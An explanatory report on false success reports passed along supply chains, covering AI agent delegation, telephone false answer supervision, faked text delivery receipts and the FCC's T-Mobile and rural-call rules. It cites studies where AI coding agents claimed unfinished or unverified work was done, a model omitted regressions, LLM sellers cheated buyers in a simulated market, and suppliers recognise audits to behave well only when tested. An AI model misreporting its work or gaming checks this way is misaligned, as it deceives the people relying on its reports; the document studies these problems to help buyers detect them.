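# False Reports of Success by Intermediaries in AI Service Supply Chains

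## Success signals and the people who depend on them

A false report of success is a message that work is finished when it is not. Such reports matter most in services that pass through several firms, where the buyer often pays on the message without seeing the work, and the party that sends the message may also gain from it. Telephone carriers have exploited this through false answer supervision, in which a carrier sends the network's "answered" signal for a call that nobody answered, and billing starts. AI services now pass through similar chains. A vendor may rent a model from one company, hand part of the job to another company's software, and pay for outside tools per use.

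Suppose a dental clinic has to cancel 200 appointments because a dentist is ill. To tell the patients, it hires a scheduling agent, an AI program that plans and carries out tasks on its own. The scheduling agent hires a messaging agent that another company runs, and the messaging agent calls a paid text-message service. A minute later, a report of "done" passes back through both agents, and the clinic reads that all 200 patients know their appointments are cancelled.

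| Party | What it sees | What it earns on |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Whether a text arrived | Nothing |
| Text-message service | Its own hand-over of each text to a phone network, and the network's reply | Each text it reports as delivered |
| Messaging agent's operator | The service's replies | A task marked "completed" |
| Scheduling agent's operator | The messaging agent's "completed" | A job reported to the clinic as done |
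| Clinic | One sentence | Nothing; it pays |

Only the patients see the outcome. The clinic will learn of any failure when people turn up for appointments that no longer exist.

Each "delivered" and "completed" in this story is a success signal, a message that a piece of work is complete, on which payment or the next step depends. The text-message service and both agents are intermediaries, firms or software agents that take on work from one party and pass some or all of it to another. The patients' phones are the end point, where the work should take effect. An independent check is evidence about the outcome that does not pass through the party whose report is in question. The clinic makes an independent check if it rings five patients. Asking the scheduling agent to make sure is not an independent check if that agent just asks the messaging agent, because every confirmation still comes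 through the intermediaries being checked.

Network engineers made a similar distinction decades ago. According to Temple University lecture notes on *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1981), knowing that a message reached the target machine is of little use, because it doesn't show whether the machine acted on the message. Only the application at the far end can confirm that.

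Designers also build limited visibility like the clinic's into these systems. The A2A Protocol, an open standard, lets agents from different vendors give each other work without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the hiring agent gets a card describing the other agent, a task ID, the task's states and whatever the task produced. The hiring agent can read the result if it is a document, but when the work happens out in the world, as with the clinic's texts, it may receive only the state "completed".

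### Principals, agents and the gold nobody sees

Economists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that acts for it the agent. This section calls the second party the contractor, to avoid confusion with AI agents. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) described a contractor who chooses an action that affects both parties and a principal who sets in advance a rule tying the fee to whatever results the principal can observe. The difficulty is that the principal cannot see the action and cannot infer it from the outcome, because the action only partly determines the outcome. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* gives the example of an insurer that cannot tell whether a thief took a car because the owner left it unlocked or because the thief was an expert.

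Arrow called this hidden action and distinguished it from hidden information, where the contractor knows something relevant that the principal does not. The clinic faces both problems, since it cannot see how hard the text-message service tried and does not know which phone networks the service reaches poorly.

The standard remedy for hidden action is to pay by result. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, work through a small case. A worker digs for gold. A good result brings the employer $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work produces the good result with probability 2/3, idling with probability 1/3. On a fixed wage the worker idles, so the employer sets the wage at zero and expects

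1/3 × $2,000 + 2/3 × $500 = $1,000.

A $100 bonus for a good result makes hard work worth the worker's while, and the employer then expects

2/3 × ($2,000 − $100) + 1/3 × $500 ≈ $1,433.

The bonus works because the employer sees the gold. Suppose instead that the employer pays the bonus whenever the worker reports gold, and never checks. The worker now does best by idling and reporting gold every time. The employer expects $1,000 − $100 = $900, which is worse than offering no bonus. Paying by result prevents idling only where someone other than the worker can observe the result, and in the clinic's chain, every party that is paid based on the result also reports it.

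Rauba and colleagues argue that software supervisors are in much the same position as the employer. A supervising agent does not automatically have access to what its sub-agents have read, and it usually sees an explanation written afterward rather than the reasoning that led to the answer. It could ask for more, but reading everything would use up much of what it saved by delegating.

Buyers pay on weak evidence of success partly because, as Arrow argued, contracts with many conditions cost money to write, understand and apply, since someone has to verify which conditions hold. This favors simple contracts, and a "completed" flag is one of the simplest conditions a contract can use.

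### Four kinds of false report

Say that twenty of the 200 patients never got the text. Quite different stories could lie behind the sentence that the clinic read.

The false report may have been an honest error, in which the text-message service's software misread a phone network's refusal as an acceptance and nobody noticed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. A coding agent, asked to fix errors about missing database tables, added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment, and the agent discovered this only after the user complained.

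An intermediary may also claim more than its evidence supports. The messaging agent learned that the service had accepted 200 texts for sending, and wrote that 200 patients knew. Yang and colleagues distinguish such claims from those the records contradict, and they point out that a claim can lack full support and still be true. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, although the final file differed from every version it had run. The program may well have worked. Such a claim becomes a false report only if the outcome turns out otherwise, but the buyer still carries a risk that nobody mentioned.

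A convenient definition of success may also be the problem. The service's terms define "delivered" as handed to the next network. All 200 replies were true by that definition, and the falsehood arose further up the chain, when somebody read the word in its ordinary sense.

The remaining possibility is deliberate falsification. The service drops texts to networks that charge it more, still returns "delivered" for them, and keeps the money it saves. A report also counts as falsified if it comes from a system that its operator built to mislead, even if no person looked at that message.

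Investigators can distinguish the kinds of false report mainly by records made at the time of the work. If the error was honest, the log contains the network's refusal, which the software misclassified. After an overclaim, the log contains no confirmation of delivery. The contract and technical documentation show how the service defined its terms and whether the buyer could have known those definitions. To establish falsification, an investigator needs evidence of knowledge or design, such as internal messages or code that returns success without attempting the work.

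Outsiders rarely get that far, so they have to look for patterns. If false reports were plain mistakes, contractors should sometimes report finished work as unfinished. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine of the builders' reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. This pattern is weak evidence of intent. Yang and colleagues note that AI judges can give credit for confident closing language, and that training on such judgements may reinforce the habit, which would produce the same pattern without any intent to deceive. The evidence within a single report can also be mixed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own record had one of them at 36 and 22, an error that did not obviously benefit it. The same report left out four regressions that the model had recorded.

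Where the false reports occur is more telling. If the clinic's missing texts were all bound for the networks that cost the service most, chance is an unlikely explanation. It is even less likely if texts also stop going missing when the service knows that someone is checking.

The harm to the clinic is much the same whichever of the four explanations is true. Twenty people turn up, the clinic has paid for twenty texts that nobody received, and it didn't try again because it believed the first attempt had worked. The missed second attempt is probably the largest loss. The cause does affect what the clinic should do next. A software fix will correct an honest error and clearer terms will settle a disagreement over wording, but a supplier that falsifies reports will adjust to whatever check the clinic adds.

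### Why layers hide responsibility

If the clinic had only one contractor, it would at least know whom to ask. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm in a chain cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but often nothing further. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how several organisations may each add standing instructions to the same model and see only their own, though all the instructions together shape what the model does.

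Some of this lack of visibility has a commercial cause. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for confidentiality. The same paper points to risks that arise only from the way the parts interact, and a false report can be one of them. The service's "delivered" is accurate under its own terms, and the messaging agent's summary interprets the word reasonably, but the clinic still receives a false statement that no single party made up.

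Blame is therefore hard to place, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Cobbe and colleagues argue that data-driven chains make this problem worse, because the firms involved can differ from one run to the next, and a customer who notices odd behaviour may struggle to trace its source. Firms tend to answer only for the components they directly control, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also notes.

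*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies contractual liability to this problem in a chain where A hires B and B hires C. A has no contract with C, so A holds B liable for the whole job and B seeks recourse from C. B also checks C's work and sends A a signed summary. This gives A someone to pursue, but A has to trust B's checking, which Tomašev and colleagues would have a third party certify. The signature proves who wrote the summary, but not that it is true. B usually earns on the same completion that C reports, so it has little reason to look hard for a failure that would cost it the fee. A also has to discover the loss before any of these claims can start. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers disclaim legal responsibility for what happens through the use of their services.

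Competition has the same effect. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to skip expensive checks to win on price or speed. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market in which something close to this happened, with GPT-5.1 playing both buyers and sellers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a large or a small problem, and the seller knew which. A thorough treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small one. An honest seller who matches treatment to problem therefore spends an average of 4 per buyer. At a price of 3, that seller loses an average of 1 per buyer, while a seller who always gives the cheap treatment earns 1.

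Over sixteen rounds, prices fell and almost all buyers entered the market. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price nearly every time, and sellers with no stated goal (the default) behaved much the same. Buyers responded to low prices and largely ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. When buyers could recognise individual sellers, total income over the sixteen rounds rose from $234 to $322 with the default sellers but fell with the self-interested ones. In single-round games, a liability rule that obliged sellers to solve the buyer's problem brought every buyer into the market, though many sellers still overcharged. Sellers instructed to care about fairness or the joint payoff mostly stayed honest.

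These results come from one model in a stylised game, and real buyers have brands, contracts and colleagues to consult. But buyers in the game learned their payoff after every round, an advantage the clinic lacks, and they still kept returning to sellers who cheated them. A buyer who receives a false report may never learn of the loss, and will see only that the cheaper supplier reports as many successes as the more expensive one.

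Telephone companies faced all of this even though their service is comparatively easy to check. A call is either answered or not, and anyone can test a route by calling a phone they own. A buyer of AI services can seldom check so easily whether a program works or a customer's complaint has been settled. It is unclear which parts of the telephone companies' experience, with both the cheating and the remedies, apply to AI services.

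## Carriers that billed for calls never answered

A telephone company rarely owns the whole path of an international call. It hands the call to a wholesale carrier, which may hand it to another, until the call reaches the company that serves the recipient's phone. Each carrier pays the next for answered time, so the moment of answering affects how much every company on the route pays or receives.

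Hammami, Lathion and Gabrielyan (2009), in *Dynamic routing based on call quality*, describe how calls ran at Switzernet, a Swiss internet telephone company. Its system used SIP (Session Initiation Protocol), a set of messages with which internet phone systems start and end calls. A call abroad went roughly like this:

1. The caller's phone sends a request, "INVITE", to Switzernet's server. A billing system checks the caller's password and balance and picks the supplier that will carry the call.
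2. The server sends the request to that supplier, which passes it on towards the called phone.
3. When the phone rings, the message "180 Ringing" comes back along the route.
4. When somebody picks up, "200 OK" comes back. This is the answer signal, and charging starts here.
5. When one side hangs up, the message "BYE" ends the call. The server reports the length of the call to the billing system.

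If the call fails, a code beginning with 4, 5 or 6 comes back instead of the 200 OK. Code 486, for example, means the line is busy.

SIP sets up the call, but the voice travels separately, so a 200 OK, the message that reports an answered call, does not show that anyone spoke. Any carrier on the route can send a false one, and the carriers before it receive the same message whether or not anyone answered. *SoK* (Sahin, Francillon and colleagues, 2017), a survey of telephone fraud, describes the same weakness in the older telephone network, where every transit carrier can alter the signalling messages that pass through it. A carrier knows the calling and called numbers and its neighbours on the route, but not the rest of the path.

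Sahin and colleagues also follow the money through a call that costs the caller $1. Suppose that the second of two transit carriers answers the call itself and passes nothing on:

| Party | Keeps from a genuine call | Keeps from the faked call |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's telephone company | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| First transit carrier | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Second transit carrier | 20 cents | 60 cents |
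| Called person's telephone company | 40 cents | Nothing |

The cheating carrier triples its income. The two companies ahead of it earn the same as they would on a real call, so nothing looks wrong in their accounts. The caller loses a dollar, and the called person's company loses 40 cents on a call it never knew about. If the caller has a flat-rate plan, the caller's company bears the loss, since it still owes 80 cents to the first transit carrier. According to ECC's *The role of E.164 numbers in international fraud and misuse* (2018), a report by a committee of European regulators, agreements between carriers typically oblige the caller's company to pay for every call from its network, fraudulent or not.

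### How carriers fake the billable time

The crudest form of false answer supervision is the one in the table. The carrier diverts the call to a recording and starts charging. Hammami and colleagues found suppliers that played a recorded ring tone, so that callers waited patiently while they were already paying. Others played a human voice picked at random from a set of recordings, in which somebody said hello and complained of not hearing the caller. TransNexus' *What is False Answer Supervision?*, a short explanation from a telecoms software vendor, describes recordings that combine the two, with ringing first and a pretended conversation afterwards. (A ring tone is poor evidence even where nobody fakes an answer: T-Mobile in the United States also played false ones to its callers.)

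A carrier can also pass the call on properly but send the answer signal at the first ring, which Sahin and colleagues call early answer. The carrier plays its own ring tone until the called person picks up, and bills for the wait. If a phone rings for 15 seconds before a conversation of 100 seconds, the carrier charges for 115 seconds and pays the next carrier for 100. If nobody picks up, the carrier still charges for the ringing and owes the next carrier nothing.

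In late disconnect, the called person hangs up, but the carrier holds back the message that would end the call on the caller's side, so billing continues.

The ECC report describes transit operators that divert only part of their traffic to recordings, which keeps complaints few and leaves the originating company with no basis for an investigation. A caller who reaches a recording may also redial, and the transit operator can then earn from the same person again.

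### A false "answered" blocks the backup route

Telephone companies usually have more than one supplier for a destination. When the preferred supplier returns a failure code, the switch offers the call to the next one, and the caller may notice only a short delay. Hammami and colleagues point out that a false answer disables this failover, because the switch receives a 200 OK and treats the call as connected. Calls keep going to the fraudulent supplier until a person notices and changes the routing by hand.

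This harm can easily exceed the false charges. Suppose a supplier cannot complete 30 of every 100 calls. If it reports those failures honestly, a good backup supplier completes nearly all of them. If it reports them as answered, 30 callers fail to get through even though a working route was available. The false reports also give the supplier a better record, with 100 successes out of 100 instead of 70.

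Switzernet found the problem when it investigated poor voice quality on calls to Yerevan, Armenia, and traced it to false signals from suppliers. Not all of these signals were necessarily fraudulent. Hammami and colleagues write that a supplier with a fault would typically play a spoken error message without sending an error code. The switch counted the call as answered and billed it, and the caller hung up after a few seconds. The supplier may simply have misconfigured its equipment, but the effect on routing was the same as with a recorded "hello".

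### Switzernet's remedy

Switzernet could measure the few seconds before callers hung up. Its engineers placed a server running the open-source routing program Kamailio between the billing system and the two suppliers for Yerevan. The billing system still chose the supplier with the higher preference, but Kamailio then either passed the call to that supplier or rejected it, with a probability that depended on how long each supplier's recent calls had lasted. A rejection acted as the failure message that the supplier had not sent, and moved the call to the other supplier. Kamailio never rejected the same call twice.

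The supplier with the shorter average call received this share of the traffic:

share = 0.1 + 0.4 × (shorter average ÷ longer average)

If one supplier's calls average 30 seconds and a competitor's average 180, the ratio is 1/6. The first supplier's share is therefore 0.1 + 0.4 × 1/6, or about 17%, and the competitor gets the other 83%. With averages of 90 and 180 seconds, the weaker supplier gets 30%, and with equal averages each gets half. A supplier whose average fell almost to zero would still get about 10%.

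Because of that minimum, when the better supplier is also the preferred one, Kamailio still diverts 17% of its calls to the supplier with 30-second calls. Some callers therefore hear a recording. But without any calls, the system could not calculate a new average, and a supplier that had repaired an unintentional fault could never regain its traffic.

The shares were also slow to update. A script ran every ten minutes, but it updated them only when the current measuring period had lasted at least 20 minutes and included at least 20 calls. A route with four calls an hour takes five hours to reach 20 calls, and the old shares apply until then. Hammami and colleagues report only how the new statistics compare with the billing records, so it is unclear how many more callers got through.

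### What call length can and cannot reveal

Average call duration was a rough but independent check because the suppliers did not fully control it. They could fake an answered call, but callers decided when to hang up, and Switzernet recorded the times on its own servers.

The formula cannot distinguish fraud from a fault, since both produce short calls. It can also mislead when there are few calls. In a sample of 20, one half-hour conversation adds about 90 seconds to the average. And it compares two suppliers only with each other, so if both cheat equally, each still gets half.

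Diverting a small share of calls barely changes a supplier's average call duration. If a supplier diverts 5% of its calls to a recording that holds callers for 15 seconds, and its other calls last 180 seconds, its average is about 172 seconds. It keeps 48% of the traffic against an honest competitor whose calls average 180 seconds.

Late disconnect is worse, because it lengthens the average call. A supplier that adds ten seconds to every call shows an average of 190 seconds when its honest competitor shows 180, and the formula gives it 52%. Early answer has a mixed effect. Of 100 attempted calls, for example, 60 might be answered after 15 seconds of ringing and last 180 seconds, while the other 40 ring for 30 seconds without an answer. An honest carrier bills for 60 calls with an average of 180 seconds. A carrier that bills from the first ring records all 100 calls as answered, with an average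 of 129 seconds, and charges for 19% more time in total. Its average looks worse, but its 100% answer rate is a better clue.

A telephone company can expose all three tricks with test calls to phones it owns:

| Trick | Test | Sign of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | Call your own phone | The call counts as answered, but the phone never rings |
| Early answer | Let the phone ring and don't pick up | Any billed time |
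| Late disconnect | Pick up, then hang up at the called end | The bill runs past the hang-up |

The smaller the share of calls that the supplier diverts, the more test calls it takes to detect the diversion. If the supplier diverts 5% of calls at random, 20 test calls have a 64% chance of hitting at least one diversion, and it takes about 60 to reach 95%. The ECC committee recommended standardised procedures for test calls and for tracing calls back.

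These odds hold only if the supplier cannot recognise the test. A test call should be a hidden test, which is a job with a known right outcome mixed into ordinary work so that the supplier cannot tell it apart. If the test phone's number receives calls only from testers, a supplier that notices this can connect those calls perfectly and keep diverting the rest.

Comparing call records from both ends removes the guesswork. If the originating company recorded a call as answered and the destination company has no record of it, a carrier in between is suspect. GSMA's *Collaborative Voice Fraud Prevention* describes a commercial system, AB Handshake, that checks each call this way and lists false answer supervision among the frauds it stops. The claims in it, including a false-positive rate of zero, are the vendor's own. The comparison also requires the destination company to take part, and companies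 that lose little to the fraud have little reason to join.

### What carriers reported in 2025

It is hard to say how common false answers are now. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which wholesale carriers reported false answer supervision more than any other fraud. The Global Leaders' Forum's *2025 GLF Fraud Report* gives more recent figures from FTI Consulting's survey of large international carriers. Only 28 carriers answered the questions about types of voice fraud, so one carrier's answer can change a result by almost four percentage points.

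Over 60% of the carriers reported low volumes of false answer supervision. No more than 18%, or five carriers, reported high volumes, and 14% reported a high financial impact on themselves. By contrast, 67% reported high volumes of international revenue share fraud, in which criminals generate calls to expensive numbers and take a cut of the charges. About 45% reported high volumes of missed-call scams, which tempt people into ringing back an expensive number. For caller ID spoofing, the figure is 59% in the chart comparing types of fraud, but 69% in the report's summary and a later chart.

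The Global Leaders' Forum attributes the low volumes to better detection and early blocking. That may be right, but a survey can count only the fraud that carriers noticed, and a supplier that diverts a few calls in a hundred is trying to avoid notice. The respondents are also among the companies best equipped to detect fraud. In the 2013 survey, about 73% of wholesale operators belonged to no industry group.

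Definitions add some uncertainty, because two carriers could easily report the same event under different names. *Fraud Mechanisms*, a set of industry diagrams, illustrates call hijacking with a transit operator that sends a call to a recorded message, and its diagram of false answer supervision by diversion is very similar. Capacity Media's *GLF publishes its sixth annual report on the state of fraud* lists call hijacking among the three main drivers of voice fraud in the 2023 survey. By 2025, however, over 60% of carriers reported low volumes of hijacking as well, so counting hijacking cases as false answers would not make false answers a leading fraud.

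Carriers that detect fraud do not always recover the money. The Forum asked carriers what share of the value they disputed had come back as credit, across all types of fraud. The share of carriers that recovered more than 40% fell from 58% in 2024 to 48% in 2025, while the share that recovered less than 10% rose from 12% to 21%. (For carriers that recovered between 30% and 40%, the text gives 23% and the chart 21%.) The survey results do not show how disputes over false answers in particular turned out.

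Part of the difficulty is that carriers often want a police report before they accept a dispute, and getting one takes time. Of the respondents, 59% thought that other evidence should be enough, such as proof from the network where the traffic should have ended. That proof matters more for a false answer because the network's records can show whether the call arrived. A police report mostly records that somebody complained.

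The industry also tries to deter cheating through reputation. Carriers that sign the Forum's code of conduct promise to take all reasonable action to keep payments from reaching the instigators of fraud. In 2025 the Forum added a review in which other carriers say, among other things, whether a company routinely rejects disputes without considering them. The threat is modest so far, as only 48% of respondents said that a carrier's compliance affected whether they would trade with it, down from 68% a year earlier.

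### Texts marked as delivered

The delivery receipt is the text-message equivalent of the answer signal. The network that serves the phone can return one after a text arrives. The receipt travels back to the sender through each intermediary, so an intermediary that drops the text can forge a receipt.

Deliberately dropping texts is known in the trade as SMS trashing. The Global Leaders' Forum defines it as discarding messages before they reach their destination, often to block legitimate communication or manipulate delivery statistics. In its 2025 survey, 26% of carriers reported high volumes of trashing and 48% reported low volumes. Carriers reported more trouble with trashing than with false answers, but less than with phishing by text, for which 61% reported high volumes. The definition of trashing does not mention faked receipts, so the 26% is at best a rough upper limit on the share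 of carriers that see many of them.

Industry bodies have paid more attention to a different problem, artificially inflated traffic, in which fraudsters generate unwanted texts to collect the fees. The delivery receipts may be true in these cases, because the texts did arrive. Commsrisk's *New SMS Dispute Process Will Combat Fraud, Says i3Forum* reports that i3Forum, an association of international wholesale carriers, responded to inflated traffic by drawing up the industry's first standard procedure for disputes over fraudulent texts. A business whose texts vanished has to prove instead that they never arrived.

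The sender of a text also has less evidence than Switzernet had. A caller who reaches a recording knows within seconds that something is wrong and hangs up, and the call's short duration is logged. When a text isn't delivered, there is no duration to check, the sender hears nothing wrong, and the recipient doesn't know to expect it.

This makes it attractive to drop a small share of the texts in a large campaign and still charge for them. Suppose a shop sends a million texts at 4 cents each through a supplier that pays 3 cents to pass each one on. The supplier earns $10,000 if it passes them all on. If it drops 3% of them and reports them as "delivered", it saves another $900, and the shop has paid $1,200 for 30,000 texts that were never passed on. Some texts always fail because phones are off or numbers are out of use, so the shop already expects losses of about this size. It may even prefer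 the dishonest supplier, whose reported delivery rate is higher than that of a competitor that reports every failure.

A sender can check a supplier's receipts by putting some real phones on the mailing list and comparing the texts that arrive with the receipts. A missing text proves little unless its receipt is marked "delivered". In that case the report was false, although a software error could still be the reason. As with test calls, the sample has to be large enough. If a supplier drops 3% of texts at random, the sender needs about 100 phones for a 95% chance of catching at least one missing text. The dental clinic in the earlier example, with 20 of its 200 texts missing, would have a 41% chance of finding a failure by ringing five patients.

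Suppliers can defeat this check by learning the test numbers. A phone that receives texts from a bank, an airline and three online shops within an hour, and never replies or makes a call, probably belongs to a tester. A supplier with a list of such numbers can deliver every text sent to them, while dropping some of the others and reporting them as delivered. Adding more test phones does not help if the supplier can identify those too. Most accounts of this practice come from firms that sell testing services, so it is unclear how common it is. Any supplier that can recognise an audit could do the same, including companies that sell access to AI models.

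A buyer can respond by replacing the test numbers often, or by using ordinary people's phones, which carry ordinary traffic. Keeping the old numbers in use also helps. If every text reaches numbers the supplier has had time to identify, but 3% of texts to new numbers go missing, the difference is evidence that the supplier treats known testers better.

Some senders have a better, independent check that is free. A bank that texts one-time login codes, for example, can see on its own website how many customers enter them. Suppose the bank splits 20,000 codes at random between two suppliers, and customers enter 90% of the codes sent through one and 87% of those sent through the other. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance with 10,000 codes per supplier, but it often would with 200.

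The bank can't tell from the comparison whether the weaker supplier is dishonest or just bad at reaching certain networks, but it can move its traffic elsewhere either way. The clinic could get similar evidence by asking patients to confirm the cancellation on its own website and then calling those who don't.

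## T-Mobile's false ring tones and the US rules for intermediate carriers

For years, T-Mobile USA customers who called somebody on another network could hear ringing before the other person's phone had started to ring. The false ring tone misled callers about how far their call had got, but it was not billing fraud because it started no charges. After an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, T-Mobile agreed in April 2018 to pay a $40 million penalty. The FCC also found that T-Mobile had reported complaints about failed calls as "resolved" based on what its contractors had done.

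The complaints concerned calls to rural areas. A long-distance carrier pays the local telephone company to deliver each call, and small rural companies generally charge more. The carrier can save money by handing the call to the cheapest intermediary, which may then look for a cheaper one. According to the FCC's *Rural Call Completion* (2018), an order that set new rules for carriers, rural calls failed largely because many companies handled each one and because carriers tried to keep their payments down. Some carriers blocked or degraded rural traffic.

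An intermediary could do this and still look reliable. If 2% of its calls go to rural numbers, and it completes half of those and 99% of the rest, it completes 98% overall. The FCC noted in a 2013 proposal that rural completion was often poor even where an intermediary's overall performance seemed acceptable.

### Ringing that only the caller could hear

According to the FCC's *T-Mobile USA, Inc* (2018), which contains the settlement and the findings behind it, T-Mobile began using servers in 2007 that generated their own ring tone instead of waiting for the ringing signal from the receiving end. Certain customers heard this tone whenever a call took longer than a set time to connect. When T-Mobile switched servers in 2013, it limited the tone to slow calls that left its network over SIP routes.

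In November 2013 the FCC banned false ring tones. From January 2014, carriers could not play ringing to a caller until the called person's provider had signalled that it was alerting that person. T-Mobile kept using the false tone and added it to more routes.

Because T-Mobile used the false tone nationwide and at all hours, the FCC concluded that the company had likely inserted it into hundreds of millions of calls a year. That figure includes all calls with a false tone, whether or not they failed. On many of them, the real ringing probably began a few seconds later and nobody noticed.

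On a failing call, though, the tone hid the failure. A caller who hears eight rings decides that nobody is home and hangs up, whereas silence would make her suspect a fault and perhaps try again or complain to T-Mobile. If she does complain after hearing the rings, the rural company appears to be at fault, because the call seems to have reached it.

The FCC did not say why T-Mobile used the tone. It says that carriers in general may play false ringing to cover the silence while a call connects slowly, so T-Mobile may only have wanted to reassure its customers. That excuse is weaker after January 2014, when the ban was in force.

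T-Mobile admitted that it had broken the ban and had not corrected its intermediaries' failures in certain rural areas. The $40 million penalty covered both. If T-Mobile played the tone on 200 million calls a year for three years after the ban, the penalty comes to less than 7 cents a call.

### Complaints "resolved" at second hand

In the summer of 2016, three rural telephone companies in Wisconsin told the FCC about more than 40 incidents in which T-Mobile customers could not reach their subscribers. In many of them, the caller heard ringing. The FCC sent the complaints to T-Mobile and asked it to contact the people affected, fix the problems and report back. In two cases, the FCC pointed out that false ringing was illegal.

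T-Mobile replied each time that it had handed the call to an intermediary and that any problem had been "resolved". It believed the intermediaries had fixed everything. It did not specifically address the ringing.

Customers kept complaining. In August three of them wrote to the FCC about continuing trouble with landlines in one exchange. T-Mobile's records showed that these three had called the company at least 13 times between 5 June and 18 August. T-Mobile then made test calls, which failed. Its records also contained 71 complaints, from 9 June to 5 October, about calls to one of the Wisconsin companies. When the FCC sorted the complaints by destination, it found similar patterns in areas served by at least seven other rural companies.

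So the FCC was reading T-Mobile's account of what the intermediaries had done, while the evidence against that account was in T-Mobile's customer service records. T-Mobile could have checked independently with one phone call to Wisconsin. The FCC's findings do not show that anyone at T-Mobile knew the word "resolved" was wrong. They are consistent with T-Mobile claiming more than its evidence supported and having little reason to look further.

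The FCC's *Rural Call Completion* (2013), a public warning to long-distance carriers, listed replies to complaints that the agency would no longer accept. Several carriers had declined to investigate because the person complaining was not their customer. One reported that it had "successfully resolved" a complaint by telling a woman that "due to living in a rural area she will experience service issues". The FCC told carriers to test the calls instead, and to move traffic permanently to routes known to work.

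The settlement put T-Mobile under supervision for three years, again largely through the company's own reports. A senior manager had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that T-Mobile had set up its compliance plan and that he or she knew of no serious breach. The risk of a perjury charge gives that manager a personal reason to be careful, but the certificate covers only what the manager knows. The settlement did not require an outsider to make any test calls.

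### Liability for the whole chain

In 2012 FCC staff had already ruled that a carrier could be liable if it knew, or should have known, that rural calls were failing and let this continue. The 2018 order turned that principle into detailed duties for first carriers, the companies that choose the first leg of a long-distance call for more than 100,000 lines. The new Improving Rural Call Quality and Reliability Act extended regulation to the intermediaries, and the FCC's *Rural Call Completion* (2019) completed the rules under it.

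| | First carrier | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Completing calls | Must prevent foreseeable rural failures and correct persistent ones | Must take reasonable steps to complete every call, rural or not |
| Monitoring on rural routes | Answers for the whole chain | Monitors each intermediary it hires |
| Public register | May use only registered intermediaries, anywhere in the chain | Must register, and check that the next intermediary has done so |
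| Possible sanctions | Fines | Fines, loss of a route, loss of registration |

The FCC used an example to explain liability for the chain. Carrier X hires intermediary A, which passes calls to B, which passes them to C. X must monitor A directly. It must also make sure that A holds B by contract to terms designed to get rural calls through, and that A or B does the same with C. X cannot avoid liability by arguing that no one knows where the call failed, or that its contract with A prohibited misconduct. X is also responsible if C plays a false ring tone.

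Monitoring A also tests B and C to some extent, because when C loses a call, A has failed to complete it. This works only if the signals that come back are accurate.

If an intermediary keeps performing badly, the first carrier must take it off the route, unless the carrier can document that no other route exists. A temporary change is not enough, because the FCC treats trouble that returns within days, weeks or months as sustained poor performance. Carriers must also compare rural with non-rural results, which should reveal any intermediary that performs well on average but poorly in rural areas.

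The FCC accepts that some calls will always fail, and it does not hold a first carrier responsible for misconduct that reasonable monitoring could not have found. But it refused to excuse carriers simply for making a good-faith effort, partly because arguments about motive would weaken enforcement. It also does not accept wilful ignorance as a defence.

USTelecom, a carriers' association, asked the FCC to reconsider. It argued that first carriers would have to answer for companies they had no contract with, and that many could renegotiate their contracts only at renewal. The FCC replied that a carrier can influence distant intermediaries through the one it hires, and pointed to a company whose contracts already allowed only one further intermediary. The FCC had also given carriers six months to prepare, and USTelecom had offered no evidence that they needed longer.

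Intermediaries have a narrower duty, since each monitors only the intermediaries it hires, but they answer directly to the FCC. The FCC can fine an intermediary without a prior warning, or publish an order requiring it to show why it should stay on the register. The intermediary must then answer with written evidence that it complies or a detailed plan for complying within 30 days. If it does neither, it loses its registration, and first carriers must stop using it within 45 days of learning of the removal. Other intermediaries may not pass it calls either, so removal shuts it out of the American market. This is a much stronger threat than the international carriers' voluntary code of conduct.

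### Why the FCC set no limit on intermediaries

Some companies wanted the FCC to limit the number of intermediate carriers in a call's chain. HD Tandem proposed a limit that carriers could exceed only with a waiver, and Inteliquent suggested a maximum of three intermediaries. Supporters argued that a limit would cost first carriers almost nothing beyond adding some contract terms. They also said that in a long chain, nobody takes responsibility for the call and faults are hard to trace.

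The FCC agreed with much of this. It wrote in 2018 that using multiple intermediaries contributed to failed rural calls, and it encouraged carriers to use fewer. But it refused to impose a limit in 2018 and 2019, because the number of hand-overs does not measure the quality of each one. A chain of two intermediaries that each complete 90% of their calls will complete 81%, while a chain of four that each complete 99% will complete about 96%. Carriers also told the FCC that they needed extra routes during natural disasters and other surges, when there would be no time to apply for a waiver from a limit.

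It did keep a limit as a condition of a safe harbour, a set of conditions that earn a carrier lighter regulation. To qualify, a first carrier must:

- allow no more than two intermediaries on a call
- be free to identify them to the FCC and to the rural company affected
- monitor their performance

In return, the carrier originally had to keep and report less data. Carriers that qualified by 26 February 2019 and still qualify are also exempt from the new quality standards when they act as intermediaries for others.

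Only two first carriers had told the FCC that they met the conditions. The FCC inferred that for nearly all the others, the benefits of never using more than two intermediaries did not outweigh the costs. That is probably right about the carriers' own costs, but it is weaker evidence of whether the limit would be worthwhile overall, because much of the harm falls on rural people who are not the carrier's customers.

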